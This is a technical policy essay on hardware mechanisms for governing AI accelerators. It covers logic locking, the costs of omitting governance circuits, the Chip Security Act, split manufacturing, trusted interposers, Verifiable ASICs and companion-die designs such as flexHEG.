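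An AI accelerator can multiply matrices without a governance block or a compatible device to communicate with, so keeping the block's algorithm secret does nothing to prevent someone from copying the accelerator. Keeping the accelerator's own design secret is more useful, at least against outsiders. Even with a complete netlist, a rival would need a new layout and new masks. To copy an analog design, the rival would also have to measure hand-drawn transistors accurately. For a resistive crossbar, the rival would also have to develop a process for making the memory cells, because photographs of the circuit don't show how the cells are made.

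Attestation could give an AI chip something like Clipper's dependence on a partner. If data centres or software suppliers refused to work with chips that could not prove their identity, a copy without a registered key would be less useful. The protection would come from secret keys and that refusal, so the circuit could be public. This protection would fail against a state that ran its own data centres and wrote its own software.

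### Camouflaged gates and logic locking

Designers have two main ways to make a circuit harder to read. Camouflaging uses gates that look alike but do different things, or adds false contacts that appear to connect wires. Logic locking adds gates that make the circuit give wrong results unless someone loads the correct secret key after manufacture.

Camouflaging is meant to stop people from working out a circuit by photographing the finished chip. If each of 100 camouflaged gates could have any of three functions, there are 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, possible circuits. But an attacker with a working chip doesn't have to try them one by one. Solver software can find an input for which the remaining candidates would give different outputs. The attacker feeds that input to the chip and discards every candidate whose output doesn't match. Since the mid-2010s researchers have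 used this method to defeat many published forms of camouflaging and locking. Later designs are meant to make each test rule out very few candidates, but researchers have found other ways to defeat a number of those. Solvers can still be slow on large arithmetic circuits, so these defences can add real work for an attacker.

Electron microscopes also threaten camouflage, since they can reveal even the doping differences that Sugawara and colleagues looked for. Nohl and colleagues expected that their approach to Mifare Classic would still have been feasible with obfuscation, but they could not say how much obfuscation would have raised the cost.

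Camouflage has a further weakness in a governance circuit, because the licence check would probably use a published signature standard. An analyst who recognised the standard would know what the circuit must calculate and could often infer the hidden gates. Camouflage would also obstruct inspectors, because it relies on the look-alike gates that Dorschel and colleagues advise designers to avoid. A regulator that wanted both inspection and camouflage would have to pay for the more expensive imaging on every sample.

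Logic locking mostly protects the designer from the foundry. Flashbots point out that it can assure the designer that the foundry is following the rules and not stealing the design, but it doesn't necessarily assure the user of anything. The foundry has the locked layout but not the key, so it can't simply make extra chips and sell them as working products. A regulator could hold the keys and activate only registered chips. This scheme would be much weaker if all the chips used one key, because the foundry could buy an activated chip and use it to test guesses at the key. On an analog accelerator, locking would protect only as much of the computation as the digital controller could disrupt.

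Locking does not stop fault injection or other physical attacks on the licence check, because the owner of an activated chip already has a working circuit. Neither defence stops a chipmaker from leaving out the governance circuitry, because the chipmaker has the original design.

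## Leaving the circuit out: mask sets, respins and Nvidia's export variants

A chipmaker can leave the governance circuit out of every chip it sells without hiding anything in the silicon. It might instead sell chips with the circuit where the law requires it and chips without it elsewhere, in which case the cost of making a second version matters.

### Four routes to an ungoverned chip

The simplest approach is to leave the governance circuit out of the design from the start. This saves the chipmaker a little silicon and some engineering work, and it doesn't delay delivery to customers.

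If the design already contains the block, the chipmaker can disable the block with a fuse. Manufacturers routinely burn fuses during testing to turn off faulty sections or to sell one design at several levels of performance, so this adds almost no cost or delay. The design has to include a suitable fuse, but engineers have an honest reason to want one. Petrie warns that flaws in his blocks could stop legitimate use of a chip, and a fuse would make chips with such a flaw usable.

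Changing a few metal masks takes longer. The gates stay where they are, but new wiring bypasses the licence check. The Bochum team's pictures of the gates would not show this change. A 180 nm design needs roughly 25 masks and a 28 nm design roughly 45. Using the prices below, and assuming every mask costs the same, replacing two would cost about $8,000 at 180 nm and $100,000 at 28 nm. A foundry that has held back some wafers before adding the metal layers might deliver the changed chips in one or two months.

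A whole new mask set lets the chipmaker remove the block and reuse its area, or move the design to another foundry. Redoing and checking the layout can take several months, and manufacturing takes about three more. Chipmakers often do respins (new manufacturing runs of a changed design) for innocent reasons. For example, Raspberry Pi revised its RP2350 microcontroller to fix security faults. An inspector's approval should therefore cover only the version examined.

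### What masks and design work cost

The most detailed public comparison of these costs, *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), is nearly ten years old. It examined which process would make data-centre accelerators cheapest overall and concluded that many should use older processes, partly because masks for newer ones cost so much. The table divides *Moonwalk*'s mask prices by the number of chips in a run. The 3 nm row uses a later estimate from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*, which also puts a 7 nm set above $10 million.

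| Node | Full mask set | Per chip, run of 1,000 | Per chip, run of 10,000 | Per chip, run of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | $105,000 | $105 | $10.50 | $1.05 |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | $700 | $70 | $7 |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | $2,250 | $225 | $22.50 |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $5,700 | $570 | $57 |
| 3 nm | about $40 million | $40,000 | $4,000 | $400 |

Other estimates for the older nodes are lower. Electronic Design's *The Economics of ASICs* gives 2018 prices of about $1.5 million for a mask set at 28 nm, $500,000 at 65 nm and under $100,000 at 180 nm, and says the 28 nm price had halved since the process was new. *Choosing an Affordable ASIC Technology*, from the chip supplier Tekmos, puts a set at $35,000 at 180 nm and $400,000 at 65 nm. Foundries seldom publish prices, so reliable figures for 2025 or 2026 are scarce. The 2017 prices may be too high for old nodes today, because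 masks tend to get cheaper as a process ages, although general inflation has pushed prices up.

Masks account for a much larger share of a chip's development cost on newer processes than on old ones. Khazraee and colleagues put the total development cost of a simple Bitcoin-mining chip at $602,000 at 180 nm, with masks making up 17 per cent, and at $2.76 million at 28 nm, with masks making up 82 per cent. A neural-network accelerator cost more to develop, at $4.3 million for 28 nm and $8.6 million for 16 nm. The researchers did not price an accelerator on a process older than 40 nm because it would have been too slow to meet their limit on response time.

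Old processes are cheaper for small runs, even when they make the chip much larger. For a design with two million gates, Tekmos calculates that 180 nm stays cheaper than 110 nm up to about 162,000 chips, and cheaper than 65 nm up to about 262,000.

A chipmaker that needs only a few chips can join a shared prototype run, in which several customers put their designs on one mask set. Tekmos' *Reducing the ASIC NRE* describes a printing area of 20 by 20 mm, typically divided into squares of 5 by 5 mm, enough for 16 designs. At the 2017 mask prices, one-sixteenth of a mask set would cost about $6,600 at 180 nm, $44,000 at 65 nm and $141,000 at 28 nm, before wafers and the organiser's charges. According to the trade site AnySilicon, shared runs at 28 nm are infrequent and their schedules inflexible. Such a run could supply enough ungoverned chips to test a design or equip a small laboratory, but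 hardly enough for a data centre.

### When omission pays

For a chipmaker that cares only about money, leaving the circuit out pays when

*N·v* > *M* + *E* + *p·F*.

Here *N* is the number of chips, *v* is the extra amount a buyer will pay for an ungoverned one, *M* is the mask cost, *E* is the engineering cost, *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty.

The *Moonwalk* figures give a rough value for *E*. Khazraee and colleagues price layout labour at about 13 cents a gate on mature nodes, and the repeated unit of their neural-network accelerator has about 1.5 million gates. Redoing that unit's layout would cost about $500,000, of which $200,000 is labour and $300,000 is software licences. Cutting one block out of an existing layout should cost less.

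The penalty *F* grows with the number of chips sold, because US export-control law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. If a chip sells for $1,000 and the chipmaker has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the maximum fine works out to an expected $200 per chip, however many are made. The table adds mask and engineering costs to find the smallest *v* at which leaving the circuit out is profitable.

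| Node | Run of 1,000 | Run of 10,000 | Run of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | $805 | $261 | $206 |
| 65 nm | $1,400 | $320 | $212 |
| 28 nm | $2,950 | $475 | $228 |

In a run of 1,000 chips, engineering is the largest cost at 180 nm, and masks are the largest at 65 and 28 nm. In a run of 10,000, the expected fine is the largest at 180 and 65 nm, but masks still cost slightly more at 28 nm. In a run of 100,000, the fine exceeds everything else at all three nodes. It overtakes masks and engineering combined at about 3,000 chips at 180 nm, 6,000 at 65 nm and 14,000 at 28 nm.

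Cheap masks therefore make it easier to omit the circuit mainly in runs of a few thousand chips, a plausible size for a specialised analog or photonic accelerator. In mass-market chips, even expensive masks do little to deter omission. For a run of 100,000 chips at 3 nm, sold at $30,000 each, masks would cost $400 per chip and expected fines would be $6,000 per chip.

These figures assume that the chipmaker has already paid for a governed version and then makes a second one without the governance block. If it left the block out from the start or switches it off with a fuse, *M* and *E* fall to almost zero, and the threshold drops to about $200 at every node. Only the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty then deter the chipmaker. A government that ordered the omission would not fine its own chipmaker, so *F* would be whatever other countries could impose.

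The value *v* is the hardest term to estimate. Most buyers with valid licences would pay little to avoid a check that never affects them. A buyer who can't get a licence might pay a lot, but not much more than a smuggler would charge for a comparable chip.

### How Nvidia fitted chips to the export rules

Nvidia's variants for China show how quickly a chipmaker can alter a product to suit a rule. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted chips that combined high processing performance with chip-to-chip links of 600 gigabytes a second or more. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The government had warned Nvidia of restrictions in August, so the company had more than a month to prepare. In early 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with a slower link and much less capacity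 for high-precision scientific arithmetic.

In October 2023 the department closed this route by replacing the tests in export class 3A090, the category for advanced AI chips. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out the simpler new tests, which depend on total processing performance and performance per unit of chip area, so slowing the link no longer helps. Within about a month, trade reports described the H20, which keeps a fast link and plenty of memory but has only about 15 per cent of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Deliveries did not begin until 2024.

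Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 do not appear to have needed new processor dies. Nvidia could slow the links on the A800 and H800 by changing settings on existing silicon. The H20 is generally understood to be an H100 die with many of its computing units switched off and different memory chips in the package. Nvidia has not published enough detail to rule out small mask changes.

Nvidia's three variants suggest that a chipmaker could sell governed and ungoverned products from the same wafers and decide during testing which chips go into each. To prevent that, a rule would have to forbid any fuse, test mode or firmware update that disables the circuit. All three variants were legal when Nvidia introduced them, so they are not evidence that the company would cheat.

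Masks for the variants also cost little compared with the sales at stake. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the China region in the three months to October 2026. That would buy about 60 mask sets at 3 nm.

### Weaving the check into useful work

Designers can discourage omission by making the governance circuit hard to separate from the computation. Petrie's design gives each of its thousands of blocks a simple task that the chip needs, such as sending data packets left or right according to one bit of their address. The transistors for this task would sit right beside those for the licence check, so tampering with either would risk damaging the other. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, so that one mistake would not unlock the whole chip.

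This is hard for an owner to overcome, because the owner has to defeat most of the blocks on a finished chip without breaking it. It is much less of an obstacle to the chipmaker, which can replace the block with a plain switch in the design code and have design software repeat the replacement ten thousand times. Khazraee and colleagues assume that layout costs depend on the complexity of a repeated unit and not on the number of copies, and the same would apply to the cost of removing the copies. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion that already has the chips. He acknowledges that his scheme needs considerable help from the leading designers.

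Spreading the blocks across the chip makes a complete omission easier to see, since an inspector could hardly overlook the absence of ten thousand identical structures. Only the layout audit that Petrie recommends would reveal a partial omission, such as one route through the chip with no blocks.

Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a governance circuit on the main chip shares the accelerator's masks, so a thief can't divert chips before the circuit is added. But the more deeply designers mix the circuit into the accelerator, the harder it is for outsiders to audit. The paper suggests keeping it in dedicated blocks whose design the chipmaker can publish, though these would also be easier to cut out. It estimates that adding such circuits to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Removing them could take a few months.

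An analog array has few places for off-switches. A crossbar with 256 rows and 256 columns has 65,536 memory cells, but the cells contain no logic that a block could take over, so a block could act only on the 512 lines at the edges, where digital circuits drive or read the array. At 180 nm, one block per line would take up about 51 square millimetres, roughly eleven times the area of ACCEL's electronic die. On a 40 nm process like Mythic's, the same blocks might need a more realistic 2 or 3 square millimetres. A designer at 180 nm could let each of eight blocks control 64 lines, but an owner would then have to defeat eight circuits instead of thousands.

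Photonic chips have a similar limit. A block can control only the modulators that put data onto the light, the heaters or electrodes that tune the light paths, and the detectors at the end. Those controls may also sit on a separate electronic die, which a chipmaker could replace without changing the photonic one.

Calibration data might give a regulator better control. Many analog and photonic chips need a table of corrections for their individual errors. A regulator could keep that table and supply it, encrypted, with each licence, so that the chip would need information an owner could not get by cutting a wire. However, anyone with the right equipment could measure the errors again, so the method would add work for an owner. It would not restrain the chipmaker, which will normally have measured the errors during testing.

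### Finding an omission, and chips nobody declared

An inspector who has the chip can often detect a missing circuit without a microscope. A chip with a working licence check should not compute without a licence, and a chip that supports attestation should produce a valid signature. These tests take minutes, leave the chip intact, and detect both a missing block and one disabled by a fuse. They do not reveal whether a secret command can switch the check off, so the inspector still needs the layout and some images to rule that out.

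If the chipmaker left the block out of its only mask set, examining one chip is enough to prove it. If it makes two versions, inspectors have to obtain a chip without the block. Random sampling from the declared supply may not help, because the chipmaker could keep every ungoverned chip out of that supply. Inspectors would do better to buy chips through resellers, or to test chips they find in data centres and at customs.

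A foundry can also print more chips than anyone declares. The extra chips need no new masks or engineering, and on old processes they cost very little. Khazraee and colleagues put the cost of a 200 mm wafer at $790 for a 180 nm process. One wafer would hold more than 6,000 dies the size of ACCEL's, so each die would cost about 13 cents before packaging and testing.

The governance circuit limits what an owner can do with such chips if it is present and working. In Petrie's main design, each request to the licensing authority contains a random number but no proof of which chip sent it. An owner could therefore pass off requests from an undeclared chip as coming from a registered one. The total amount of computing would still depend on how many licences the authority issued, but the authority would no longer know which chips were using them or where those chips were.

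One of Petrie's alternative blocks deals with this better. It holds a secret key, which a trusted facility writes into antifuses after manufacture, and the authority keeps a copy. An extra chip that never passed through the facility has no key and can't accept a licence. This separates manufacture from programming, as the Clipper scheme did. However, an owner may try to extract the stored key, and a key doesn't help if the foundry also changes a metal mask to bypass the check on the extra chips.

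Counting masks and wafers makes overproduction harder, and the whistleblower programmes that Scher and Thiergart recommend would make it riskier. In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean.com's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (2026). In the earlier example, a chipmaker that sold 10,000 ungoverned chips at $1,000 each could be fined $20 million, and the informant could receive $2 million to $6 million. Khazraee and colleagues put a layout engineer's salary at $95,000. Several engineers would have to know about a second layout, so rewards this large could raise *p* considerably. But the bill covers illegal exports, and it would pay nothing for reporting a missing governance circuit that no law required.

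### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to creating such a requirement is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop AI chip smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42 to 0. Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include it in the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law, and Congress had not released the final text.

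*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, so that it could check whether anyone had diverted them. A breach would count as a violation of export-control law and carry the same fines. But the definition of a mechanism includes on-site audits, regular statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, and timed location signals, so a chipmaker could comply without any governance circuitry.

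The amendment also states that the Act does not direct the department to require a kill switch, require a location check that involves physical changes to hardware, or apply the rules to a foundry that does not also design the chips. These provisions would therefore not cover a foundry that overproduced another firm's chips, although other export laws might.

Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account. Around the start of December, the company said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which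 can report where its chips are. Such software works on chips already in service, so it avoids the years of delay that new circuitry would bring.

Few analog, photonic or neuromorphic chips would come under the Act. The June text covers only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft explicitly excluded edge devices, the market that Mythic and BrainChip sell to. A 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee defined the covered chips by export class, chiefly 3A090. A chip's score for that class is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Mythic says its M1076 performs about 25 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 200, below the class minimum of 1,600.

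A faster photonic chip might cross that line, but whether it does could depend on how the regulator counts operations. ACCEL's developers count its operations in two ways, and the results differ about fifteenfold. In January 2025, the department added a note to the class telling officials to presume that a logic chip made at 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip unless the seller shows otherwise (Federal Register, 2025). The presumption doesn't apply to a 180 nm chip with conventional transistors.

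A Chinese firm that has SMIC make its chips and sells them in China would normally be outside the Act, because it exports nothing from the United States. Such chips could still weaken the rules for American ones. Huizenga's text lets the department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips that the requirements don't cover.

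## A trusted companion die: split manufacturing, stacked control chips and Verifiable ASICs

If a regulator cannot trust the foundry that makes an accelerator, another factory could make the part that enforces the rules. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide a chip or package between factories. Most aim to protect an honest owner from a dishonest foundry. Governance circuitry also has to work when the owner is dishonest, which makes some of the designs much less useful.

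### Two foundries for one chip

Foundries make a chip's transistors first, then add several layers of metal wiring on top. In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and another adds the wiring. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, pursued the idea from 2011 through its Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) program. The solicitation, republished by the contract-notice site SAM Daily (2011), called for offshore foundries to make the transistors and trusted US facilities to add the wiring. Slides from IARPA's *TIC Proposers Day* (2011) allot 15 to 25 masks to the first foundry and 1 to 8 to the second, and describe the half-finished wafers as "offshore-produced raw material".

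Split manufacturing protects the chip by hiding part of the design from the first foundry. A trojan in a licence check has to connect to the wire that carries the approval signal, and that wire may exist only on the masks of the second, trusted foundry. The first foundry would see thousands of similar gates and couldn't easily tell which ones to alter. The trusted foundry can't observe the chip once it is running.

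Split manufacturing also limits overproduction, because extra dies from the first foundry don't work until someone adds the upper wiring. If the second foundry counts the wafers it receives and finishes only the declared number, the surplus is useless unless another plant can complete it.

Split manufacturing appears to reduce performance only slightly. A 2014 conference paper, whose abstract SemiWiki reproduces, reports negligible losses of speed and area when the chip is split after the first metal layer, with measurements from 130 nm test chips. Splitting that low hides nearly all the connections from the first foundry, but the trusted foundry then has to print some of the finest wires. Hiding only the top few layers is easier for the trusted foundry but less secure, because design software places connected gates close together and the first foundry could use this to guess many of the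 missing wires.

A more serious weakness for governance is that the secret lasts only until the first sale. The first foundry can then buy a finished accelerator, recover the netlist as Nohl and colleagues did with Mifare Classic, and alter the next batch. Makers of military chips can try to prevent this by keeping finished chips away from the foundry.

The economic case is also weaker on mature nodes. IARPA wanted access to commercial foundries' high-performance processes, but a chipmaker that needs only 180 nm could have an accredited US supplier make the whole chip. Analog chips with resistive memory may be an exception, because the memory cells usually sit among the metal layers. Research groups often buy partly finished wafers from a foundry and add the cells elsewhere. The second facility could be the trusted one, and it could inspect the foundry's gates before covering them.

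### Control layers and interposers

A designer can also stack a trusted chip on top of an untrusted one instead of dividing a single chip. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal by Valamehr and others to stack a control layer on an ordinary processor. The layer taps selected wires inside the processor, so it can read sensitive signals and reroute them. On an accelerator, such a layer might count multiplications directly or interrupt the signal that starts each one.

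But the control layer reaches those signals through connections that the untrusted foundry built. Valamehr and others acknowledge that if the foundry alters these connections, the layer may receive false readings or lose control altogether. The processor also has to reserve space for the taps. Because it is a commodity part, it has to work for customers who never buy the control layer, so anyone who gets a processor without the layer has an unrestricted chip.

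Nabeel and colleagues put the trusted circuitry underneath, in an active interposer. An interposer is a slab of silicon that carries the wires between several small chips, called chiplets, in one package, and an active one also contains transistors. Theirs holds all the communication circuits, and every message between chiplets has to pass through it.

The interposer checks each request to read or write shared memory against a list of rules and blocks any request they don't allow. A rule can specify the chiplet, the range of addresses and even a data value, such as a secret key that must not leave a certain area. The interposer also attaches each chiplet's identity number itself, so one chiplet can't pose as another. It can't monitor computation inside a chiplet.

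Nabeel and colleagues tested this on a simulated system of 64 small processor cores, with 65 nm chiplets on a 90 nm interposer. Adding the security features increased the delay on the slowest signal path by 1 per cent, power use by 13 per cent and the area taken up by gates by 9 per cent, but the dies did not have to grow. Photographing the gates of the whole 6.2 square millimetre interposer would take about four days at the Bochum team's 90 nm imaging rate.

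*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports an average slowdown of about 4 per cent for a more realistic 64-core system. Programs with heavy memory traffic slowed most. AI work moves a lot of data, but much of the slowdown comes from keeping the cores' local copies of memory consistent, which a simple accelerator might not need to do. The secured system used 3.2 per cent less power than an unsecured one with a passive interposer, but it also had its voltage regulators and network circuits moved into the interposer, so the comparison doesn't isolate security's effect on power use.

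For governance, an interposer could count the data entering and leaving the compute chiplet and stop the flow when a licence ran out. It would suit a mature-node accelerator, because Williams and colleagues expect interposers to come from 65 or 90 nm processes that a domestic trusted foundry can offer. However, Nabeel and colleagues assume that a trusted party assembles and runs the system. They exclude fault injection and side-channel attacks by the user, so their results don't show how well the interposer would resist an owner trying to defeat it.

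Williams and colleagues also criticise the simpler idea of putting the root of trust on a separate chiplet. Such a chiplet receives only what the network sends it, and other chiplets may be able to bypass it when they communicate. A governance companion therefore has to control a path that the accelerator needs to operate.

### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) suggests using a slow chip from a trusted older foundry to check a fast chip from an untrusted one. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one application.) The fast chip returns its answer with a mathematical proof that the answer is correct. The slow chip checks the proof, ideally with much less work than repeating the calculation.

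The calculation first has to take the form of an arithmetic circuit, made of layers of additions and multiplications. All the numbers are remainders after division by a large prime *p*. The slow chip knows the inputs and receives a claimed output. It combines the output values into a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point. The fast chip then has to justify the result with a value for the previous layer at another random point. This repeats layer by layer back to the inputs, where the slow chip can check the value itself.

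This works because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points. If the claimed output is wrong, the fast chip almost always has to make a false claim about each layer in turn, and the last false claim fails when checked against the known inputs. Wahby and colleagues compare the process to cross-examination.

If the circuit has *d* layers of *w* operations each and *n* outputs, a wrong answer gets through with probability below about

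(log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 5*d* log<sub>2</sub> *w*)/*p*.

With 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, 16,384 outputs, and a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, that is less than one in 10<sup>15</sup>. The limit holds however much computing power the fast chip has and whatever changes the foundry made. Inspection under a microscope offers no comparable assurance. The slow chip's work grows with *d* log<sub>2</sub> *w* plus the number of inputs and outputs. That sum is about 33,000 in this example, while the full calculation takes about 328,000 operations. The actual saving is smaller because this comparison leaves out constant factors.

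Wahby and colleagues found that, counting the resources used by both chips, the pair beats a single trusted chip that does the calculation directly only under two conditions. The untrusted process must be more than a decade ahead of the trusted one, and the calculation must fit naturally into an arithmetic circuit with tens of thousands of operations. With a 350 nm trusted chip and a 7 nm untrusted one, the pair broke even on a 1,024-point transform used in signal processing and did two to three times better on larger ones. Even at break-even, the pair used orders of magnitude more resources than the untrusted chip running without proofs. These figures come from circuit synthesis, simulation and a model of resource use, because the team did not manufacture the chips.

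The comparison also left out the work of preparing the slow chip's random challenges. Someone trusted must prepare them in advance, and one set takes about as much work as the calculation itself. Wahby and colleagues assumed that many slow chips would share the sets and that a courier would deliver them on hard drives. At 10,000 proofs a second, a 10-terabyte drive would last about a day. Their next paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), called this assumption "preposterous" and counted the preparation work. The new design breaks even on running costs at about 30 identical calculations in parallel and handles problems 500 times larger, but it still needs a wide gap between the two processes.

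Few unconventional AI chips would meet that condition. Akida's 28 nm process entered production about 12 years after 180 nm, so a 180 nm checking chip would barely qualify. For ACCEL's 180 nm electronics, the checking chip would need a process from the late 1980s, and a trusted 180 nm foundry could make the whole electronic die for less.

Ordinary neural networks also fit the method poorly. They use many comparisons, for example to replace negative numbers with zero, and comparisons make an arithmetic circuit much larger.

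A more basic problem for governance is that a valid proof shows that a calculation was correct, but not that it was permitted. The chip could correctly multiply two matrices that its owner had no licence to multiply. Owners already want correct answers, so the proof mainly protects them from the foundry. It could help a regulator check a declaration, such as a claim that a data centre ran a certain approved model. But it would not reveal extra work that the chip did between proofs, unless the slow chip also controlled everything going in and out. Wahby and colleagues do assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the slow one, and that the slow one may have a kill switch. Those two features would do more to enforce a licence than the proof itself.

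Analog chips fit even less well, because the proof requires exact equality. An analog result that is off by 1 per cent is wrong in this arithmetic, so even an untampered chip would fail every time.

The trusted chip could run a looser check on a single crossbar. It would assign each row a random sign *r<sub>i</sub>*, either +1 or −1, and compute *u<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *r<sub>i</sub>G<sub>ij</sub>* once for the stored weights. After each run, it would compare Σ<sub>i</sub> *r<sub>i</sub>I<sub>i</sub>* with Σ<sub>j</sub> *u<sub>j</sub>V<sub>j</sub>*, which should be equal apart from noise. For a 256-by-256 crossbar, the comparison takes 256 multiplications, while repeating the whole calculation takes 65,536.

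If each output has a typical error of σ, the errors in 256 outputs add up to about 16σ, so the checker would have to tolerate differences of about 32σ. A foundry could therefore shift one output by 20σ and usually escape notice. The check might reveal that an owner had loaded different weights from the ones declared, since that is a much larger change, but it provides far less certainty than the digital proof.

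### A guarantee processor in the same package

The most developed proposal for a governance companion is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which Petrie and Aarne set out in 2025. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks its work against rules that authorised parties can update, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The guarantee processor could be a block on the accelerator, a chiplet beside it, part of the memory or a separate network device. Petrie and Aarne suggest an open design, and possibly having guarantee processors from several makers vote.

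In their preferred version, the guarantee processor controls an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through on their way to the accelerator. The interlock can record the traffic, encrypt what leaves the enclosure and block anything that breaks a rule. It treats the accelerator as a black box, so engineers could adapt it to an unfamiliar design without knowing much about how that design works. This helps with analog and photonic chips, which differ from one another far more than GPUs do.

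An interlock has to process data as fast as it arrives. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power encrypting all the traffic on each of three paths would take.

| Path | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | Share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the package | about 3,000 | about 11% |
| Links between accelerators | 900 | about 3% |
| Connection to the rest of the server | 128 | about 0.5% |

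These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could lower them. The guarantee processor would need more capacity if it also checked the accelerator's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest enough capacity to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. As a rough guess, they would accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in the total cost of a data centre, or 5 per cent if regulations required it.

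Designers of photonic accelerators often put the circuits that drive the modulators and read the detectors on a separate electronic die, as Lightelligence does in PACE, and this die is a natural place for the trusted companion. If a trusted foundry made it, the governance circuitry could read every number before it became light and every result afterwards. ACCEL is a partial exception because it can take in an image directly as light, so its electronic die receives only what comes out of the glass, though it could still withhold the result.

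The companion would also make metering easier. Clock cycles are a poor measure of analog work, but a companion that feeds a crossbar can count the sets of inputs it sends. A 256 by 256 array performs 65,536 multiplications on each set, however long it takes, so the regulator would need to know only the array's size to convert the count into multiplications.

On analog chips such as Mythic's, the arrays and their converters normally share a die. Moving the converters to a companion would mean sending up to 512 analog signals per array between the two dies. At the 10-micrometre spacing that Nabeel and colleagues used, 512 connections would cover only about 0.05 square millimetres, but every crossing adds noise, and precision is already the main weakness of analog computing. A designer would more likely leave the converters in place and put the companion on the digital connection, where it is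 easier to replace.

### Running the accelerator without its companion

All these arrangements depend on the accelerator being useless, or at least much less useful, without the companion. Whether that holds depends on who is trying to separate the two.

The owner of a finished package faces the hardest task. The two dies may be bonded face to face, and the owner would have to prise them apart delicately, without damage, on every unit. Tapping the connections between the dies may be easier. They are typically tens of micrometres across, much larger than the wires inside either die, so an attacker could reach them with less precise equipment. Petrie and Aarne concede that add-on hardware is easier to separate from an accelerator than circuitry on the same die, and they rely on the secure enclosure to prevent separation.

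A packaging firm or a thief who gets the compute dies before assembly needs a substitute for the companion die, but doesn't have to separate the two. If the companion is only a digital circuit that controls whether the compute die can be used, an ordinary FPGA board might work, as it already does for the differential-equation solver. If the companion contains a photonic chip's modulator drivers and detector circuits, they would have to design and manufacture another electronic die, which would deter a small company more than a state.

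The chipmaker can order the electronic die from another foundry without the governance block. A regulator could make this harder by requiring a trusted packaging firm to receive and account for every compute die.

A substitute companion is useless only if the compute die itself rejects it. The designer could add a small lock to the compute die that sends the companion a random number and enables the array only after a correct reply. A minimal encryption core would take up about 0.02 square millimetres at 180 nm, less than half a per cent of a die the size of ACCEL's. Each die would also need its own key, as in Petrie's keyed version of the licensing block.

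The untrusted foundry makes the lock, so a little of the original problem remains. But inspectors would have far less to check than if all the governance circuitry were on the compute die. At the Bochum team's 90 nm rate, photographing the lock's gates would take about 20 minutes, plus the time to follow the wires to the switches it controls. A purely photonic die has no transistors, so it can't contain such a lock.

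### Firmware and calibration data as a lock

Petrie and Aarne describe another way to bind the parts together. The enclosure would contain a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences in the material around it. Opening the enclosure changes the material and destroys the key. If the accelerator's firmware is stored encrypted, nobody can decrypt it without the key, so the accelerator can't start.

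They point out that the firmware is the same for every device, which is a serious flaw because an attacker who obtains one copy can unlock them all, and a single rogue employee could leak it. Many unconventional chips also have little firmware to lock. A digital neuromorphic chip may need it, but an array of memory cells or waveguides runs no code. Any firmware for such an array is on the controller, which an attacker would replace anyway.

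Petrie and Aarne mention "tuned coefficients" as an alternative to firmware. On an analog or photonic accelerator, these could be the chip's calibration table. This seems at first to answer the objection, because a table from one chip is of little use on another, so leaking one table would unlock only one chip.

In practice, the manufacturer may keep all the tables in one place. At two bytes for each of the 65,536 cells in a 256 by 256 crossbar, a table takes up about 130 kilobytes. The tables for 10,000 such chips would total 1.3 gigabytes, which an employee could carry out on a memory stick. To avoid this, the companion could calibrate the accelerator after assembly and store the only copy of the result under its own key. The manufacturer would lose records that help it diagnose faults, which seems acceptable.

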